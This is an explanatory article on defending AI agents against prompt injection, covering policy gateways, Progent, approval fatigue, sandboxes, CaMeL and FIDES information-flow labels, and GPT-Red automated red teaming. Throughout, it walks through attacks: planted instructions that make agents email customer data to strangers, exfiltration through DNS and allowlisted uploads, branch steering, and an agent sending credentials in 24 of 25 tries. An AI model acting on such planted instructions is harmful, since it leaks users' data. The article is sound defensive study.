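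Here are three rules for the shop's database and email tools:

```
// Rule 1: look up the logged-in customer's own orders
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopDb___get_orders",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:...:gateway/shop"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("customer_id") &&
  principal.getTag("customer_id") == context.input.customerId
};

// Rule 2: use the email tool
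permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Mail___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:...:gateway/shop"
);

// Rule 3: never email anyone except the logged-in customer
forbid (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Mail___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:...:gateway/shop"
)
unless {
  principal.hasTag("email") &&
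  principal.getTag("email") == context.input.to
};
```

An `OAuthUser` is someone who logged in with a token, and a tag is one of the token's claims. `&&` means "and", and the dots replace part of the gateway's address. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, a call goes through only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. If there are no rules, the gateway blocks everything.

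Suppose an instruction planted in Anna's spreadsheet gets the model to request the orders of Ben, customer B207. Rule 1 is the only permit rule for the database tool. The call matches the rule's user type, tool and gateway, but the claim is A118 and the argument is B207, so the condition is false. No permit rule applies, so the gateway denies the call.

The model then calls the email tool to send Anna's order history to a stranger. Rule 2 permits the call because it lets any logged-in customer's session use the email tool. But Rule 3 forbids it because the recipient's address differs from the one in Anna's token. A forbid rule overrides a permit rule, so the gateway denies this call as well.

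Rule 3 protects against later mistakes that a recipient condition in rule 2 would not prevent. If a colleague adds a permit rule that lets the assistant write to couriers and makes it too broad, the new rule has no effect until somebody deliberately changes rule 3. However, rule 3 checks only the `to` field, so it leaves a gap if the email tool also accepts addresses for copies.

### Signed facts and arguments from the model

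Rule 1 is strong because it compares whatever customer number the model passes as an argument with the number in Anna's signed token, which the model can't change.

Many rules have no signed fact to use. AWS's rule against late refunds uses the order date that the model wrote in the tool call. AWS's claim that the rule denies every refund more than 90 days after the order is therefore true only if that date is correct. The date affects only the check, so if text in a ticket leads the model to enter a recent date for an old order, the refund passes. The model also supplies the refund amount, but the $500 limit doesn't have this weakness because the tool pays out exactly the amount that the gateway checked.

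The refund tool could look up the date itself, or the rule could compare the date with the result of an earlier call. Around the end of July 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar with rules that can refer to earlier calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour. AWS also shows a rule that permits a transfer only to an account that the agent has just looked up. The shop could require the order number and date in the refund call to match those returned by a lookup in the same session.

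Such rules can also cap a running total, but this is easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats AWS's example of an agent with a $5,000 limit that sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word makes the rule add up requested transfers instead, so it blocks the third.

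The history also covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. A limit of two refunds per session resets when a customer opens a new chat, so a limit per customer belongs in the refund tool. InfoQ also reports that rules that refer to earlier calls can't be formally analyzed the way other Cedar rules can.

### Checking the rules

An administrator can describe a rule in ordinary English and let a language model translate it into Cedar. AWS then checks the translation in two stages. The first compares the rule with a schema, which lists the tools and the types of argument each one takes. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that the service generates this schema from the tools' descriptions. A rule about a tool that doesn't exist fails at this stage. In the second stage, a program called Cedar Analysis turns the rule into a mathematical formula and looks for logical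 errors. It can prove that no request can satisfy a condition, without trying requests one at a time.

When a team attaches its rules to a gateway, the program analyses the whole set together. It can also compare an old set with a new one. AWS gives an example of each kind of problem:

| Problem | AWS's example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The rule permits nothing | A refund requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum | Nobody gets a refund under this rule |
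| The rule permits everything | The bulk discount for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 | Every order gets the discount |
| Two rules conflict | One permits Gold customers' refunds below $100, another forbids them below $500 | The permit rule never has any effect |
| A change widens a rule | The ban on discounts for limited editions now covers only orders above 200 items | An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount |

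A reviewer could easily miss the last error, because the developer added a condition and the rule looks stricter. But the condition narrows the exception, so the rule permits more.

Formal analysis can't establish whether a valid rule is the one the administrator wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an example, probably by accident. The stated requirement allows refunds of $500 or less, but the rule permits only amounts below 500, so the gateway would deny a refund of exactly $500. The rule is logically sound, but a careful reading or a test request at the limit would expose the error.

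The gateway also uses the rules before the model makes any call. When an agent asks which tools exist, the gateway leaves out those that the current rules would always deny. If no permit rule covers the tool that deletes customer accounts, for example, the list omits it. The email tool stays on the list because the rules sometimes allow it. Omitting a tool prevents pointless calls and keeps planted instructions from exploiting its description. The protection still comes from the denial, since the gateway would also block a call to an unlisted tool if the model happened to produce its name.

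Since June 2026, rules have also been able to call content filters. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) says the filters can detect prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive data in a tool's inputs and outputs. In Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a filter returns a score from 0 to 1 and the rule compares it with a threshold. The shop could use this to block emails that seem to contain personal data. The comparison is exact, but the rule still has the filter's false alarms and misses because it relies on the filter's score.

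### Progent, which writes rules for each task

AWS's rules usually apply to many tasks, so they must allow anything one of those tasks might need. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a research system that writes separate rules for each task.

A language model first reads the user's request and the list of tools, but no outside text. It then writes rules that allow the tools the task needs and limit their arguments, and Progent blocks all other calls. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email.

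Alice's list includes a request to summarize the user's recent mail and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model therefore proposes new rules that also allow reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which might lead the model to propose a rule that allows sending email.

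Before any proposal takes effect, a solver (a program that checks logical formulas) compares it with the current rules. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that they allow nothing new. The limit on Slack posts meets this condition. The rule for sending email doesn't, so Progent asks for approval, as it did when the model first proposed Slack. An attacker who fools the model still can't add a permission without approval.

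In their main tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by automatically approving every request. Even so, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark with planted instructions, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the benefit came from the first set of rules, which reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed the first rules and every proposed expansion, the rate fell to zero.

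AgentDojo probably suits this method well because its attacks often require a tool or recipient that the user's task doesn't need. ASB was harder because some of its malicious tools have names and descriptions very similar to those of useful ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent checks tool calls but not the agent's answers, that its guarantees depend on correct rules, and that a planted instruction may still lead to an update that loosens those rules. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permitted calls.

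In AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's updates needed approval, but these were the hard cases, because Alice's to-do list and the stranger's instruction both arrived by email and required new permissions.

### Approval by a person

Asking a person for approval is already common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems that pause for approval while the agent is working. The difficulty is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

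Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor changed one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

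Anthropic had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing the prompts with a classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. But that was just as true early in a session, so the decline looks like fatigue.

Tired users also turn the prompts off. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had rules that let the agent run an interpreter such as Python without asking, which lets it do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a script's name but not what the script would do.

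In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who set rules in advance blocked less overreach than people who did not. The study asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group had to allow or deny every action, and it blocked 60% of the overreaching actions. A second group saw only the actions that a model had flagged, and it blocked 54%. The third group, which first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, blocked 40%.

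The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so participants still had to make most decisions when the assistant was about to act. They approved 67% of the actions that overstepped when asked about them, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. The "never" rules stopped every action they covered, but there were only 16. Yan's assistant overstepped without any attacker, and the difference from the second group wasn't statistically reliable after correction. Still, the results suggest that a rule helps mainly when it decides in advance whether an action is allowed.

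Software could also learn rules from a user's past approvals. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect only fatigue.

All this suggests that approval requests should be rare and informative. At the shop, the gateway can handle ordinary refunds by rule and send only those above $500 to an employee, along with the order, the amount and the customer's history. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed but only 3% of its individual requests. The difference suggests that people don't approve everything by reflex, though plans also give them more to disagree with.

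### Sandboxes for generated code

Rules on tool calls can do little to control the shop's Python tool, because every call is a request to run code, with an entire program as the argument. Asking an employee to read each program would bring back the fatigue problem, so the shop runs the code in a sandbox, where it can access very little.

| Limit | Setting for the shop's scripts | What it prevents |
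|---|---|---|
| Files | Read the customer's spreadsheet and a copy of her orders; write to one temporary folder | Reading other customers' files or changing the shop's software |
| Network | No connections at all, including lookups of website names | Sending the bank transactions to an outsider |
| Credentials | None | Using the shop's accounts from inside a script |
| Time | Stop after ten seconds, then delete the whole environment | Endless loops, and leftover files that a later script might read |

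The limits depend on each other. Anthropic requires both file and network isolation for Claude Code. File isolation keeps a hijacked agent from changing sensitive system files, and network isolation keeps it from sending out whatever it can read. At the shop, a script still needs to read Anna's bank transactions, so only network isolation keeps it from sending them out.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes sandboxes of different strengths. For Claude on the web, Anthropic runs code in temporary containers on its own servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code runs on the developer's machine, where the operating system confines its changes to the project folder and blocks network access by default. This sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer asks about actions that can't reach anything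 important. Claude Cowork is for people who are less able to judge technical commands, so it runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

Sandboxes also help when the user makes the mistake. In an Anthropic red-team exercise, a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to collect cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A permission prompt would have gone to the employee who gave the instruction, but limits on file access and outgoing connections don't depend on anyone recognising the trick.

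Anthropic says that a sandbox needs maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring, and that a tight sandbox blocks useful work that requires the network. A company can narrow the permissions further by checking each operation separately. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents a system for scripts in a small language that has no built-in access to files or anything else on the machine. A script can act only through operations that the system provides, and each operation needs permission from a Cedar rule. This gives precise control, but the shop's assistant could not use Python or its spreadsheet libraries.

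Data can still leave a sandbox through a connection left open. AWS advertised its Code Interpreter's "Sandbox" mode as completely isolated. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that the mode still allowed DNS lookups, which code inside could use to receive commands and send out data. AWS received the report in September 2025, released a fix in November and then withdrew it. In December it decided to change only the documentation. It closed the gap in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

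How much an attacker could have stolen depended on the sandbox's credentials. The default role in AWS's starter kit could read every storage bucket in the customer's account and every secret in the account's password store. Without such a role, the attacker could have taken only the data already in the sandbox.

A sandbox also must be active before the agent reads anything. InfoQ describes a flaw in which Claude Code processed a project's settings, which could start a program, before asking the user whether to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before processing them.

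Claude Cowork's sandbox needed access to Anthropic's own servers, which also offer file storage to every customer. A malicious file got Claude to upload the user's documents to the attacker's account there, and the network check allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist. EchoLeak's image had similarly got out through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted. Anthropic kept the connection but added a proxy that accepts only the token issued to that user's virtual machine. An upload with an attacker's credentials now fails, even though it goes to an approved address.

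## Limiting where data may flow

The gateway's rules mostly check one tool call at a time, but calls that are harmless individually can leak data in combination. Suppose the shop also gives the assistant to its employees. Clara, who works in customer support, may look up any customer and email couriers, suppliers and other outsiders, so the gateway has to permit both kinds of call in her session. If a planted instruction gets the assistant to look up Ben and email his record to a stranger, both calls are within Clara's permissions. Banning emails after a lookup would prevent the theft, but it would also block almost every legitimate reply.

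The shop needs a rule that applies to the data no matter which tools handle it. Information-flow control provides one by labeling data and checking the labels before the data leaves.

### Labels and the rule that blocks a flow

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have influenced the data. A result computed from several inputs inherits the strictest combination of their labels. If z comes from x and y, then

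readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

and z is trusted only if x and y both are. This is cautious, because a summary of two documents may contain nothing from one of them. But nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a language model used. The scheme is much older than language models, and goes back to a 1976 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules that use the labels. A tool call satisfies the "trusted action" rule if the agent chose it with no untrusted data in its context. A call that sends data satisfies the "permitted flow" rule if the data's label allows every recipient to read it. Consequential actions such as payments must satisfy the trusted action rule, while calls that send data out must satisfy at least one of the two.

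Suppose Clara asks the assistant to find out what happened to the order in ticket 512 and email the answer to Anna. A stranger copied into the thread has planted an instruction to send Ben's record to an outside address.

| Data | Who may read it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Clara's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| Ticket 512 | Anna and the staff | Untrusted |
| Anna's order | Anna and the staff | Untrusted, since customers type some fields |
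| Ben's record | Ben and the staff | Untrusted, for the same reason |
| Honest reply, written from the ticket and Anna's order | Anna and the staff | Untrusted |
| Stranger's email, written from the ticket and Ben's record | The staff only | Untrusted |

If the model obeys the planted instruction, it can still look up Ben, because a lookup sends nothing out. The email to the stranger then fails the trusted action rule, because the model decided to send it after reading an untrusted ticket, and the permitted flow rule, because the stranger isn't a permitted reader. The legitimate reply to Anna also fails the trusted action rule, but she may read everything in it, so the permitted flow rule lets it through. Unlike a filter, this check still works if the model translates or paraphrases Ben's record, because the label doesn't depend on the wording.

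Once the assistant has read Ben's record, everything it writes in that conversation gets the staff-only label, including its legitimate reply to Anna. The attacker gets no data but still stops the assistant from answering her. The two best-known systems, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem by keeping most outside text away from the model that plans.

### CaMeL writes the plan before anyone reads the data

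Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. One plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while the other reads the text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds labels to this split. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

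1. The planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores each result in a variable, which the planning model doesn't see.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value.
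4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and passes these labels on to anything computed from the value.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool, its arguments and their labels. It allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

For Clara's request, the plan might look like this:

```python
ticket = read_ticket(512)
number = ask_quarantined(f"Find the order number in: {ticket}")
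order = get_order(number)
answer = ask_quarantined(f"Explain what happened to: {order}")
send_email("anna@example.com", answer)
```

The stranger's instruction can't add a recipient or another lookup, because the planning model finished the program before the interpreter opened the ticket. But it can still corrupt a value the program uses. If it gets the quarantined model to return Ben's order number, the program fetches Ben's order and tries to email the details to Anna. The labels block that email because Anna isn't among the readers of Ben's order.

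### FIDES lets the planner look, at a price

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses a step, receives the result and chooses the next. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores that data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so the model might receive a ticket's number and date but not its text.

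The planner can pass the variable to another tool unread, or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also open the variable, but the whole conversation then takes on the stricter label, which rules out some later actions. In CaMeL, the planning model can't open the variable. It can write branches for different results into its program, but it has to write them all in advance.

FIDES can also limit how much information reaches the planner. Suppose Clara asks the assistant to do whatever ticket 512 requires. The planner can have the quarantined model return exactly one of "track", "replace" or "refund", and then read that word. A policy can accept this because a choice among three fixed words cannot carry a planted instruction. But the attacker can still influence which word is returned, so the shop should include only actions it could tolerate being chosen wrongly.

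Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it on an agent that handles bug reports for a public software project. One report contains a planted instruction to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. The framework lets the agent read the file, which is labeled "private", but blocks the comment because comments are public. It then prompts a person to decide whether to make an exception.

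### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, bank and chat tasks. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its variables but no policy checks, and none once the checks were added. An ordinary agent with the same labels and policies also stopped every attack, so the benefit of FIDES is the tasks it can still complete. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

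| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Bank | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The averages over the four settings are 84%, 42% and 50%. The paper's headline claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks is relative to the ordinary agent under the same policies, not to an unprotected one. With o1, a model better at reasoning, this lead grew to 16 points.

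CaMeL's original evaluation recorded only two successful attacks on AgentDojo, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Later reruns confirm the security but find a much larger drop in task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, adapted CaMeL's published code and ran it on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59.

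*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran each of the bank's 16 tasks three times with CaMeL's policies off and three times with them on. Turning the policies on reduced completed runs from 32 of 48 to 18 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 attacked runs without the policies and in none with them. Writing the plan in advance therefore stopped almost all attacks with a moderate loss of utility, while the policies stopped the rest but kept many legitimate tasks from being completed.

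The plan alone does so well partly because of the benchmark. Garby and colleagues found that in two thirds of the banking test cases, the attack needs an action that a sensible plan for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment when the user asked for a summary of transactions. One exception is a task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool and used the file's contents to select the branch. This gave the attacker back the control that CaMeL is supposed to remove.

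### What the guarantee covers

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL guarantees that the agent makes only tool calls included in a plan built from trusted information, and that every call complies with the policy. Untrusted data can decide which of the plan's branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

FIDES guarantees that if two databases differ only in their confidential entries, and the same sequence of tool calls is applied to both, an outsider will see the same results. Costa and colleagues prove this for direct flows of data, but the guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from which calls the agent made.

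Both guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The user's request is honest. Someone who types a malicious request is outside the guarantee.
- The tools and their descriptions are honest. A malicious MCP server that hides instructions in a tool's description would reach the planning model directly.
- The labels are correct, and so are the policies.

The first assumption fits Clara better than it fits the shop's customers. If the system treats a customer's message as trusted, the trusted action rule would let that customer have Ben's record sent to herself. The shop should therefore always require the permitted flow rule in customers' sessions and keep the gateway rule that restricts lookups to the customer's own orders.

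Even when every assumption holds, a planted sentence can make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, which the agent will send to someone entitled to read it. Labels also cannot show whether an instruction is a good one when the user has asked the agent to follow it. If Clara tells the assistant to pay invoices as written, it will pay a forged one. Garby and colleagues found that several independent systems failed on the same kind of task, which suggests a limit of the whole approach.

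### Lost flexibility

An agent can't plan some tasks without reading the data. Costa and colleagues classify only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks this way, but about 43% of its bank and chat tasks. Alice's to-do list, which was difficult for Progent, is an example, because the agent can't plan its actions until it has read her email.

CaMeL reduces task completion less when the underlying model is stronger. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without data policies on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which several agents share professional tasks. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. A better planning model writes better programs, but it still can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

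Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair because an unprotected agent in a real company would have to ask a person before each consequential action. They therefore count approvals as well as completed tasks. With o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals over all the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19 and completed a similar share. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent could complete 24.3% of tasks and FIDES 50.1%. Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, reached 59.1% by informing the planner of the labels and policies so that it could avoid violations.

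Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. For an emailed to-do list with ten items, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. This is a sensible way to reduce approval fatigue, but it makes that one approval more important. Kolluri and colleagues assume the user would catch an attack, but most of Anthropic's paid testers did not.

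Randori, Garby and colleagues' agent, lets the planning model write endorsements into the plan before the model has seen any outside data. Using GPT-5.2 with label checks always on, Randori completed 36 of 48 bank runs, twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies on. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment based on a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

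CaMeL also wastes work when it discovers a violation late in a plan. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before it runs. It turns the plan's code into a diagram of all the steps it could take, and a program called a model checker searches the diagram exhaustively for a path that breaks a rule. A rule might require that someone approves a shutdown before the agent disconnects a computer. If the checker finds a path without the approval, the planning model gets a description of that path and repairs the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had warned that Python is hard to analyse this way. CaMeLoT can analyse CaMeL's restricted Python because it leaves out the most difficult constructs, but CaMeLoT only approximates loops and so may reject some safe plans.

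### Labels that spread and labels that are missing

In a long conversation, restrictive labels tend to accumulate until all the data is marked as untrusted and off-limits to anyone outside. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion". Microsoft lists it among the limits of its release, because if the model directly reads one untrusted bug report, the rest of the run becomes untrusted.

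Hiding data in variables delays the spread of labels, and so does labelling single fields instead of whole results. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests replacing hard labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. A one-word answer drawn from a long confidential file would then be restricted less than a full summary. This would permit more tasks, but an estimate could be too low and let through data that a strict label would block. Relaxing labels for signed sources is safer, because a program can verify that a document came from, say, the shop's own developers.

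Developers also have to assign the labels. In Microsoft's framework, a tool they forget to label counts as trusted and public, so the mistake removes protection without warning. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which is clearly better for the shop because a forgotten label would block useful work and somebody would notice.

Programs can derive many labels from information that already exists. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, though others may also have received it. In Microsoft's example, a few lines of code in the tool that fetches bug reports mark each report as untrusted and as either public or private, depending on the project. At the shop, the customer number on an order could likewise determine who may read it.

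The perfect security scores depend on correct labels too. For their test, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack uses. The test therefore measures what correct labels can do, but the shop doesn't know which fields attackers will choose. If nobody marked delivery notes as untrusted, the system would treat an instruction planted in one as trusted data.

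### Leaks through the path the agent takes

An agent can reveal a secret without sending it. Suppose an agent emails the courier only when a customer's account is marked as a fraud risk. The email may contain only a parcel number, but the courier can still infer from receiving it that the account is marked. FIDES excludes such flows from its guarantee because blocking them would forbid nearly every public action after the agent had read anything secret.

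In CaMeL's strict mode, everything done under a condition also receives that condition's label. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels that follow only the data are not enough for some plans with branches, and notes that the strict mode was designed for this case. Garby and colleagues found that gaps remain. CaMeL labels a variable when a branch changes it, but not when the program skips that branch, although the unchanged value can be just as revealing. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop that its label tracking does not cover. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and enough retries could reveal all of it.

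A stranger who controls only a ticket can't write the plan's code, so these gaps are probably harder to exploit than an unlabelled field. Garby and colleagues' remedy is LLMbda, a small programming language that labels every value, including those used in retries. They give a computer-checked proof that secrets can't affect a program's public results, except for whether the program finishes. An agent written in LLMbda, such as Randori, tests its plan on artificial data until the plan works, and only then uses the real data. The proof doesn't cover a plan that endorses the wrong data as trustworthy.

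Attackers can also steer an agent into a branch that its plan already contains. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are especially vulnerable, since their plans need branches for many possible screens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows that a fake button can lead such an agent into a dangerous but valid branch. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) addresses this by having a trusted step set the permitted tools and destinations for each branch before the agent looks at the screen. A fake button can still select the wrong branch, but these permissions limit what the agent can do there.

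### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all using GPT-5.2 and each protected by CaMeL without data policies. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarising all job applicants. A coordinating agent got the applicants' data from a database agent, had its quarantined model summarise the data, and put the summary into a message to a notification agent.

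The notification agent treated that whole message as its user's request. An instruction planted in the database was still in the summary, so it reached a planning model as trusted text. The notification agent wrote a plan that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. No agent broke its own rules, but the label "untrusted" was lost when the text passed from one agent to the next.

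Peters-Gill and colleagues' fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. One holds the instruction, which the interpreter rejects if any of it came from a tool's output. The other holds data in variables, which keep their labels and which the receiving planner can't read. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the average attack success rate per test case was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The agents generally completed only slightly fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL than with CaMeL on each agent.

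The results behind these averages differ widely between models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 but none against GPT-5.5, so this set of attacks can't measure how much CaMeL protects the stronger model.

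## Training the model to resist attacks

In the last of those tests, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, probably in part because OpenAI had trained it on injections written by another model. Filters, rules and labels don't change the model, but model developers can also train it to ignore planted instructions.

### The laboratories' case

Controls outside the model have trouble with instructions whose meaning depends on the task. Suppose ticket 512 contains a request to send the replacement parcel to the customer's office and, further down, another to send the customer's order history to an accountant. Clara would want the assistant to carry out the first and ignore the second, but both arrive in untrusted text and use tools the assistant needs. The gateway receives only a tool call, and a label shows only where the text came from. The model reads Clara's request together with the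 whole ticket, so it is in the best position to judge what Clara wants.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue for training the model itself to resist attacks. They call external filters brittle and say the attacks work because the model confuses untrusted data with trusted instructions. A trained model can also ignore one planted sentence and still use the rest of an email, whereas many filters discard the whole email.

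Such training needs a large supply of successful attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) argues that human testers can't produce enough attacks or enough variety. With too few examples, a model learns to recognise those particular attacks and stays vulnerable to others. The laboratories therefore use automated red teaming to generate the training attacks.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attack model, which OpenAI trained against its browser agent. In one simulated case, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and a planted email caused it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI argues that it can stay ahead of outside attackers because it has more computing power, knows its own defences and can read the agent's hidden reasoning. These are real advantages, but an outsider can still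 succeed with a single attack that OpenAI missed.

OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like online scams, will probably never be fully solved. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that it isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Both views are consistent with Pant and colleagues' proof that training can't provide a guarantee.

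### How GPT-Red works

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, its current attack model, in July 2026 and keeps it for internal use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) built it from GPT-5.5 by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The training used about as much computing power as the same stage of training for a recent GPT-5 model.

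In the threat model for indirect injections, GPT-Red may alter a single tool response, such as a search result, or a small set of unprivileged files, such as a downloaded market report. It may not alter privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will alter. Its goals include sending out simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory.

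GPT-Red can test an attack before submitting it. It writes the attack to a file and passes the file to a query tool, which inserts the text in the permitted place and runs the target model (the defender). The tool returns the defender's actions, feedback from judges, and often the probability the defender gave to each token. GPT-Red then edits the file and tries again. It can also write programs that test many variants at once. In an experiment with a different attack model, refining one attack over a series of queries succeeded more often than using the same number of queries for independent attempts.

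GPT-Red and the defenders train against each other, a method called self-play. Each round has seven steps:

1. The software picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attack must achieve, and gives GPT-Red the information that the threat model allows.
3. GPT-Red tests attacks with the query tool and submits one. The software discards the test runs.
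4. Programs and model judges check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
5. The software inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The software computes both rewards. GPT-Red earns its reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

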